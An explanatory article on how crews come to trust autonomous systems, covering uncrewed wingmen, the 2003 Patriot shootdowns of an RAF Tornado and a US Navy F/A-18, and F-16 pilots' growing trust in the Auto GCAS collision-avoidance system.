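# Predictability and Trust When Autonomous Systems Operate Alongside Crewed Aircraft, Ships and Vehicles

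## Why crews hesitate to work near autonomous systems

An autonomous system chooses its own actions within a task that people have set, unlike a machine that a person steers remotely. Armed forces, shipping companies and mines are bringing autonomous systems close to crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles. Crews can often influence how closely they work with these systems. When they cannot predict what a system will do, they may keep farther away from it, take over its controls, switch it off or leave it parked.

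A fighter pilot flying with an uncrewed wingman, a jet that keeps formation and carries out tasks under its own software, might expect it to turn left to stay inside its patrol area, only to see it turn right, towards the pilot. If the software has a fault, the pilot should override the turn or get out of the way. But the wingman may have detected another aircraft that the pilot has not seen, and an override would then send it into that aircraft. If the two jets are a kilometre apart and closing at 200 metres per second, the pilot has five seconds to decide. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the US Air Force test pilot Greg Search (2026) describes a milder case from testing, in which he overrode an inappropriate turn by a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), one of the uncrewed jets that the service wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters.

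### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly, whether or not anyone could foresee how. Predictability is how well an observer can foresee what the system will do next. It depends on the observer as well as the machine. The engineer who wrote the wingman's turning logic might have expected the right turn that startled the pilot.

Suppose two autonomous wingmen each fail on average once in 100 tasks, by turning towards the crewed lead aircraft. The first warns the pilot 30 seconds before it fails, and the second gives no warning. If the pilot needs five seconds to react and move clear, the first leaves 25 seconds to spare, so the pilot can attend to other things until a warning comes. With the second, which is just as reliable, the pilot must either watch every task or stay far enough away that a wrong turn does no harm.

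The warnings also have to be reliable. If the first wingman also raises five false alarms in those 100 tasks, only one warning in six is genuine. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) notes that frequent false alarms and needless activations can lead people to turn a system off. It cites a pilot who thought one mistake by an automatic ground-collision system would probably be enough.

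Experiments support the comparison, up to a point. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, reports that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one. Operators could find a way to handle the constant fault, and people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Most of the research in the review used simplified simulations, in which mistakes could not hurt anyone.

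In the driving-simulator study *Under pressure*, by contrast, drivers of a simulated automated car lost more trust after an explicit failure (a ransomware attack) than after a silent one (turn signals that stopped working). Drivers who are busy with something else tend to miss a silent failure. Because a ransom demand is itself alarming, the study does not isolate the effect of a warning, but it suggests that trust sometimes stays steady only because nobody noticed the fault.

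In flight tests, one autonomous aircraft unsettled its crew even though it flew well. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed some 200 hours of tests on a two-seat light aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Several of them work for Ribbit, the Canadian company that supplied the software. In cruise, the software always flew more smoothly and held the flight path better than the test pilot, and trust slowly rose. Just after lift-off, however, any sudden downward pitch caused stress and distrust in the pilot, even when the movement was safe. The pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch throughout the take-off roll and initial climb. A cockpit camera recorded this at the time, which makes it stronger evidence than the trust ratings, which two pilots and three engineers gave afterwards while reviewing recordings.

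Predictability also limits improvisation, which Search argues is the reason to pay for an autonomous aircraft at all. The paper also argues that operators under stress will reject anything they do not understand unless someone teaches them to judge surprises on their merits. This is a fair objection to requiring that crews foresee every move, but a weaker objection to requiring predictable limits. A pilot who cannot predict an autonomous wingman's route through a patrol area can still plan around it, provided that it never leaves the area and never comes closer than an agreed distance.

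### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to risk harm from a system because they expect it to behave well. Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as using it, flying near it or leaving it switched on. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Factors other than trust also affect reliance. A pilot who trusts an autonomous wingman may leave it idle because setting it up takes longer than the task, while one who distrusts it may fly beside it under orders. Operators who are confident in their own skill but not in the machine's tend to prefer manual control. In the Ribbit tests, the pilot sometimes took over the taxiing out of impatience, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human would.

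Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the current conditions. When trust exceeds ability, people rely on the system for things it cannot do, which researchers call misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and risked losing their benefits. Hesitation can therefore be well calibrated, for example if a pilot stays well away from an autonomous wingman that really does turn without warning.

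A crew cannot calibrate its trust well with a single overall level, because an autonomous wingman may hold formation well but rejoin it badly, or fly safely in clear air but poorly when its sensors degrade. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust matches such differences between functions and over time.

They sort the information people base trust on into three categories. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliably it has met the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as intended. The pilot in the opening example might have seen the wingman make 50 correct turns (performance), might know the rule by which it picks a direction (process), and might know that its designers meant it for patrols at a distance, not for close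 formation (purpose).

Predictability belongs to both of the first two grounds for trust, performance and process. Lee and See list it under performance in their text, but their table of earlier studies lists one author's "predictability" under process. Both classifications make sense because a crew can learn to predict a machine's behavior by watching it or by understanding how it works. Predictions based on watching are reliable only in conditions similar to those the crew has already seen. Trust based on one ground is also more fragile than trust based on several.

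Trust lags behind events. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can account for how it changes. In its simplest form, the equation is dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ, where T is present trust, T* is the level the machine's current behaviour would eventually support, and τ is a time constant. Trust changes fastest just after a fault, when the gap between T and T* is widest, and closes about 63 percent of that gap in time τ. In one set of experiments, a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance.

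Trust needs evidence to recover, so it may not return as smoothly as it fell, although the equation would allow it to. A crew can judge a machine that steers or pumps only by letting it do so. Once they switch it off, they stop learning about it, and an early bad impression can outlast the fault that caused it. Two pilots who begin with slightly different levels of trust may end up with one using the wingman every day and the other never using it. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which trust dropped immediately after a failure and then recovered fully. A crew that can refuse the next flight may never regain that trust.

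### What a machine teammate has to offer

Research on human-agent teaming, which studies people and machines working on a shared task, has settled on observability, predictability and directability as the three requirements for a machine teammate. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) lists only observability and directability, and includes knowing what the machine will do next in observability. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) treats mutual predictability as a separate challenge. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines all three requirements together.

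Observability means that a teammate shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. In the wingman example, a display would show the pilot that the wingman has detected traffic. Predictability means that others can foresee a teammate's actions well enough to count on them when planning their own. The pilot would know beforehand that the wingman breaks right when it detects traffic. Directability means that others can change what a teammate does, by a command or by something softer such as a warning. The pilot could give a heading command that takes effect within the five seconds.

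Johnson and colleagues apply each requirement in both directions, so the wingman must also read the pilot's signals and take the pilot's likely moves into account. They do not ask designers to maximise any of the three requirements, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, says that what the operator sees must be informative enough to make intervention effective. Models of transparency describe in more detail what the operator's display should show. Transparency here means information given to people during operation about what a system perceives, intends and is unsure of.

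To some extent, one requirement can make up for another. A test pilot can work beside a fairly unpredictable aircraft if an override always works and there is room to use it. In a tight formation there is no time to use the override, so the aircraft has to be predictable. The three requirements are a design framework, though, and do not establish how much each one changes what crews do.

### Reasons to hold back

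Collision is the first concern for anyone sharing air, water or a road with an autonomous system. Perceived danger changes people's behaviour even when the system stays the same. In an experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers reported less trust, took over more often and monitored more in a high-risk drive than in a low-risk one.

When the machine carries weapons, the crew may also fear that it will fire on them. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 senior officers at two US war colleges. Each officer read nine randomised descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology. Their trust fell sharply when the technology used lethal force autonomously, and rose when it protected friendly forces and seldom misidentified targets. One officer wanted better than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system that had no human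 to hold accountable. The officers were a convenience sample judging a hypothetical war, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

Some of this unease extends to drones flown remotely by human pilots. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports a survey, conducted in 2014 and early 2015, of about 450 US troops who direct or observe air strikes from the ground. Although the drones had human pilots, respondents still wanted pilots with "skin in the game". The paper distinguishes confidence, the belief that an aircraft can do the mission, from trust, the willingness to use it. Experience of controlling armed drones in combat made no statistically significant difference to which aircraft the troops preferred. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks that, in their experience, ground controllers who worked with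 drone crews did come to trust them. The survey does not settle this disagreement, because its sample was not random and most respondents had little experience with drones. If the survey is right, being able to predict a system better will not remove all of the crews' objections, because they also object that nobody aboard shares the risk.

Watching the machine also takes attention away from flying. Search describes a pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter who can spare attention for one command to the wingman every five minutes. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, while people with several other tasks missed many, and experienced pilots did no better. Crews nearly always have other tasks, so an uncrewed partner that needs constant watching may leave them with less capacity than they had alone.

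Crews may also hesitate because they expect to be blamed for an autonomous system's mistakes. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to a machine, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust influenced the decision to delegate more when participants believed their partner was a machine. The experimenters suggested that people see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as wholly their own with a machine. A pilot who expects to answer for an autonomous wingman's mistakes has good reason to limit what it does on its own, and Search therefore calls for official guidance to specify what operators are responsible for as conditions change.

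Finally, a pilot can ask a human wingman over the radio why they turned, and can discuss the turn again after landing. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute on trust in uncrewed wingmen treats knowing how and why the software decides as vital. It proposes specialists in each air wing to interpret the software's decisions for aircrew. These specialists might help before and after a flight, but they would do little during the five seconds of the turn, when the crew needs a reason short enough to read at a glance.

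### Buying a system and using it

An autonomous system is adopted only when the units it is for use it. The decision to buy it comes earlier, usually from people who will never fly, sail or drive beside it. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) reports that the CCA programme has a new production line that can build 150 aircraft a year. But Search writes that the investment will pay off only if warfighters choose to integrate the aircraft themselves.

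Evidence of adoption has to come from the units: how many missions include the machine, how close crews let it come, how often they override it, and whether they leave it on when they don't have to. These figures need careful interpretation, because a low flight count may not reflect distrust. A squadron may leave its autonomous wingmen on the ground because it lacks spare parts, trained staff or permission to use the airspace.

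## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from its own side, killing all three people aboard. Crews on the ground operated the system. Pilots who distrusted it could stay out of range of its missiles if their route allowed, but they could not switch it off.

### How Patriot decides to fire

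A Patriot battery has a radar, a truck-mounted control station and several missile launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, the computer starts a running record of its path, called a track, and classifies the object by its speed, height and direction. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery also sends a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. Two soldiers in the control station then see the track as a symbol showing its classification, such as unknown aircraft or ballistic missile.

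*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the operator's role in firing depends on Patriot's mode. In semi-automatic mode, no missile launches until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the automatic mode "near-autonomous" because the software runs the engagement and people keep a veto.

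When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. The engagement logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and early studies that Hawley took part in suggested that its algorithms were too "brittle" for that setting, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. Crews used the mode anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent after the war and then cut its crews' training and experience.

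Earlier exercises had already shown that Patriot batteries could fire on friendly aircraft. UPI (2003) describes a 1988 exercise in which the organisers jammed IFF and radio. When friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6 percent. A later simulation found that friendly aircraft left their expected paths for between 30 and 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of hitting a friendly aircraft by 86 percent without letting any additional enemy aircraft through. A crew has time to wait that long when the target is an aircraft, but probably not when it is a missile coming straight at them.

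### The RAF Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, establishes that a Patriot missile destroyed RAF Tornado ZG710 at 2348 on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March local time. Press accounts date the loss anywhere from 22 to 24 March.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground staff had checked its IFF before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the two-man crew did not know they needed them.

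As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A symbol on the battery's screen showed a missile heading directly for the crew. The battery challenged the track and got no reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

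The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and its crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, instantly killing both men aboard.

According to the ministry, the soldiers launched the missile after the track had met every criterion, so people took part in the decision. But almost everything they knew came from the computer's classification and the missing IFF reply. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The ministry calls them fully trained but says their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The training had also taught them to engage early and trust the system. If they had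 held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a similar view of the soldiers' conduct. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced discipline.

### The US Navy F/A-18

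After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers in standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, prepared for ballistic missiles, but could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala when Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reconstructs the scene at Echo Battery. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battery earlier in the war but relied on unnamed Army sources for that night. By their account, the symbol on the display indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the computer predicted that it would land on Echo's own position. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered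 the battery to ready its launchers. Two missiles launched before anyone could open the display page that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director meant only to prepare the launchers when giving the order "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The system already had a missile track, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

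The same order would have been safe in semi-automatic mode, because ready launchers would have waited for an operator's approval. In automatic mode without standby, the order would have been unnecessary, and everyone would have known that the system could fire on a missile track at any moment. Using standby as a safeguard turned the order to make the launchers ready into a decision to fire, although its name suggested only preparation. To foresee its effect, the director had to remember both the launchers' status and the engagement mode, and work out within seconds what they meant together. Crews also got no practice during standby in what would happen when they left it.

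NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a related finding by Central Command's investigators, who said in their summary, without giving details, that soldiers had violated the procedures for "obtaining launch status".

Accounts differ on what the radars detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. There was no ballistic missile, and in his account the interceptor's own seeker, which searches for a target as the interceptor closes in, found White's jet instead. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. The two accounts may partly overlap. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how Patriot radars that were close together and following the same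 aircraft could produce false ballistic missile paths, or "ghost tracks".

Central Command found that matching reports from different batteries made the operators increasingly confident. Agreement between two radars is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but it proves little if interference between the radars creates the false track, because both may show it.

Recordings might have resolved this, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. Soldiers had complained that the recorders often broke and that spares were scarce. For the Tornado, the RAF did have the aircraft's accident data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Even so, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found the data on the Patriot incidents often insufficient to establish exact causes. An auditable decision log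 would need to preserve the launchers' state and the mode as well as the radar picture.

White reported seeing the launches and died six seconds later, according to UPI. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

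White's flight leader was nearly shot down too. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles farther south, saw its system reclassify his F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, which their greater distance gave them time to do. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to act on anything it showed. Holding fire was right that day because the tracks were apparently friendly aircraft, but a real missile among them would probably have got through.

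### How pilots responded

Pilots were wary of Patriot before White's death. In his last email home, quoted by UPI, White described air routes that kept aircraft from colliding and kept them away from Patriot batteries. Between the deaths of the Tornado crew and White's death ten days later, a British commander announced that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". The standby order may have been part of that revision.

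In *The Unseen War*, his history of the air campaign, Benjamin Lambeth writes that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. An article by Trench Art on the clash between an F-16 and a Patriot battery quotes the book at length. When a Patriot radar locked onto their aircraft, some pilots released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the airborne control aircraft to get the lock broken. "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," one F-16 pilot said. These recollections, from pilots who chose to talk, describe specific actions that distracted crews and disrupted flights, but they do not show how many changed their routes or abandoned tasks.

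Near Najaf on 24 or 25 March (accounts differ), a Patriot radar locked onto an F-16, and the pilot launched a radar-homing missile. It wrecked the battery's radar but hurt nobody. Riggs was with the battery, and an article preserved in the AI Incident Database quotes him recalling that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. UPI, citing The Washington Post, says the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode.

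The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American. If so, the attack was a mistaken identification much like the Army's own, and is weak evidence that pilots distrusted Patriot. Other pilots' reactions to the attack are better evidence. Lambeth quotes one who complained that pilots had no idea where the batteries were and that the radars regularly locked onto their aircraft. That pilot was glad that nobody was hurt, but saw the damage as leaving one fewer radar that could target them.

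These pilots could not tell a routine radar lock from the start of an engagement. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said that nobody had told coalition aircrews that Patriot could show their aircraft as missiles. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a Patriot unit in Jordan had encountered false missile tracks before the invasion. The Army did not pass this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

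### Competing explanations

Hawley blames the way the Army used automation more than any single component. He argues that its leaders trusted the system naively and did not prepare crews to supervise it, which is quite different from running each engagement by hand. Supervision was also hard because automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence the software's reasoning before it fired. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are poor at staying alert through the boredom, and an operator who has lost track of the situation cannot catch up in the one minute that remains. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

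This diagnosis has some support from before the shootdowns. Hawley set out the risks in a 1992 working paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The paper was unpublished at the time, and the remark comes from Hawley's own account, but the ministry's inquiry independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

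What Riggs saw in Kuwait only partly fits the charge that crews trusted Patriot naively. Soldiers there knew that their screens showed missiles that did not exist, and a battalion commander demanded that a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, tell him what was wrong. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. On the night White died, the symbol looked unlike any false track they had seen. Crews knew that the system made mistakes, but this gave them little to act on because they could not tell which symbols were false.

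The Defense Science Board gives more weight to equipment. It lists Mode 4 IFF first among three shortfalls. The system had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The second shortfall is weak data sharing between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third is a largely automatic operating method, with operators trained to trust the software. The board thought this method suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

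Because friendly sorties so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, even a rare error mattered. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles over the war beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all missile symbols would have been friendly aircraft. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks, which would make the true proportion far higher. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. A crew could therefore have watched the system hit every real missile and still have had good reason to doubt the next symbol. To calibrate their trust, they needed to know how often the symbol was wrong in that airspace, as well as how often the interceptor hit.

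Ding looks further back, to how the Pentagon bought the software. Raytheon developed it in a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, and the soldiers who would use it had little say until the end, when changes were expensive. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because crews had so little time and information to decide whether to overrule the computer.

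Alpha Battery's decision to wait is evidence that crews could catch an error when they had time to look, but Echo had only seconds. Hawley also criticises the development process, so the disagreement is mainly about how much crews with better training could have achieved with the same machine. The two shootdowns do not support a single remedy. The ministry's inquiry concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado. If Hawley is right that Echo fired at a missile that did not exist, a reply from White's transponder might not have helped, because the false track was separate from the jet. In that case, requiring a person to approve the launch after the launchers came to ready would have been more useful, provided that person had time to check the target's speed.

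### Restrictions and continued service

After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force, which controlled when Army air defence units could engage, withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came that it needed to stop. According to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

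The officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft's IFF be tested against a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US Defense Science Board called for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

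The Army added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. It also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script.

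Patriot stayed in service. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, described trials of a new software version in 2012 and 2013, and Ukraine later used the system against Russia. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot as of 2017.

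## How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic collision-avoidance system

Pilots who feared Patriot over Iraq could not switch it off, but F-16 pilots can switch off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control when their aircraft is about to hit the ground. After the US Air Force began fielding it in September 2014, some units flew with it off. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots over the next few years and found that their trust rose from moderate at best to very high.

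Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious after a hard turn that drained blood from the brain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

A Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the crash rate had stayed the same despite numerous ground-warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that pilots turned warning systems off because of nuisance alarms, and that a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. The council's case revived a project that had begun in 1984. The project had used up its US Air Force funding by 1996, when its engineers looked for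 foreign partners and found Sweden.

### Recovering at the last moment

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's inertial navigation system to locate it on a stored digital map of the terrain. The software projects the flight path and compares it with a profile of the ground ahead, which it builds from the map using the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override the recovery, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

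*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three principles that the engineers followed, in order of priority. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, second not interfere with the mission, and third avoid collisions.

Ranking crash prevention last makes sense because a system that pilots switch off prevents nothing. Suppose one version could prevent 98 percent of these crashes but annoyed pilots so much that they used it on only half their flights, while a less intrusive version could prevent 90 percent and was always left on. If every flight were equally dangerous, the first would prevent 49 percent of crashes and the second 90 percent. The engineers designed the real system to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record, so they gave up little by ranking the mission above crash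 prevention.

### Why false activations were the main threat

Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low to avoid radar, so their normal flying can resemble the start of a crash. If the system began a recovery too early, it would pull them out of an attack they had under control, which engineers call a nuisance activation. To prevent this, engineers had to find out how late a recovery must begin for pilots not to consider it interference.

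In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier work had used height above the ground as its measure, but the same height can be ample in level flight and too little in a steep dive, so the new tests used time.

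Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last point at which a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. The same figure works for different aircraft because the calculation of that point already includes how sharply each one can turn and climb.

Those 1.5 seconds also had to allow for the system's errors. The map, the navigation and the model of the recovery are all slightly wrong, so the software must start the pull-up early enough to cover the combined errors, but no more than 1.5 seconds early. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height each second, which leaves about 190 metres for all the errors together. The pull-up also has to be hard, because a gentle one would need to begin sooner.

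Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to build their trust. The pilots also liked the recovery because it matched their training. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the test pilots to plot their trust against the system's ability. The 11 who did so trusted it too little at first and still slightly too little at the end. But these pilots had helped to develop Auto GCAS, and the paper warns that this may have biased them in its favour.

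Other pilots were harder to persuade. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air-safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" among pilots despite the lives the system might save. False activations were only part of the reason. Koltai and colleagues heard that some people in the Air Force thought these crashes weeded out weak pilots. Several test pilots said Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but did not mention their own safety. There was also a rumour that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it.

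### Three years of surveys and interviews

The field study examined pilots who had not developed the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that the researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and released a large survey in April 2015. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results from about 500 F-16 pilots.

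| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and many were confused about it. Early errors made them uncertain, and their reaction depended on what they thought had caused the errors and how much technical information they had. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report from that year's interviews that pilots attributed faults to hardware, and that this was one of the factors that shaped their trust. A pilot who blames a bad sensor can still trust the software. The interviews also showed, surprisingly, that activations did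 not damage reputations.

Some units had a policy of flying with Auto GCAS off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Lyons gives no reason for these policies, but turning it off in formation could have been justified caution. The software checks the flight path against terrain but not against other aircraft, so an abrupt roll and pull-up beside a wingman could cause a midair collision.

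By the second year, pilots knew the system better and had begun to find it predictable. Their trust rose even though they were increasingly concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year a fix was on its way, and Lyons notes that pilots could understand these activations, predict them and do something about them. Like the constant faults in Lee and See's review, false activations may damage trust less once pilots can foresee them, although the promise of a fix may also have made these ones easier to tolerate.

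### What the researchers credited

A pair of chevrons helped pilots predict when the system would act. They appear on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot that shows flight data. As a collision approaches, the chevrons move in from the sides, and they meet when the recovery begins. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up before the system does.

Test pilots had disagreed about whether to show the chevrons. Some worried that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could get. According to Koltai and colleagues, pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could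 also change how operational pilots flew. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing, in which they dive at a target on the ground and fire their guns. This could be a sensible way to decide when to end a dive or the risk-taking that the test pilots feared, and Lyons doesn't report the altitudes needed to tell which.

Recorded saves (activations that the Air Force credits with preventing a crash) did more to change opinion. The first, over Syria, was public by February 2015 and was already boosting trust strongly in the study's first year. Lyons calls the later rescue of a student the "tipping point" because there was a video of it.

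On 5 May 2016 a student pilot from an allied country passed out during a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard. As the F-16 dived, Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness and pulled up harder. In AOPA's *automation saves another pilot*, the student recalls seeming to wake up in bed, then hearing the instructor screaming "recover, recover" and seeing a cockpit that made no sense. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported that September that Aviation Week had published the head-up display recording and that this was the fourth confirmed save. By the study's third year, Lyons said, the video was "kind of legendary".

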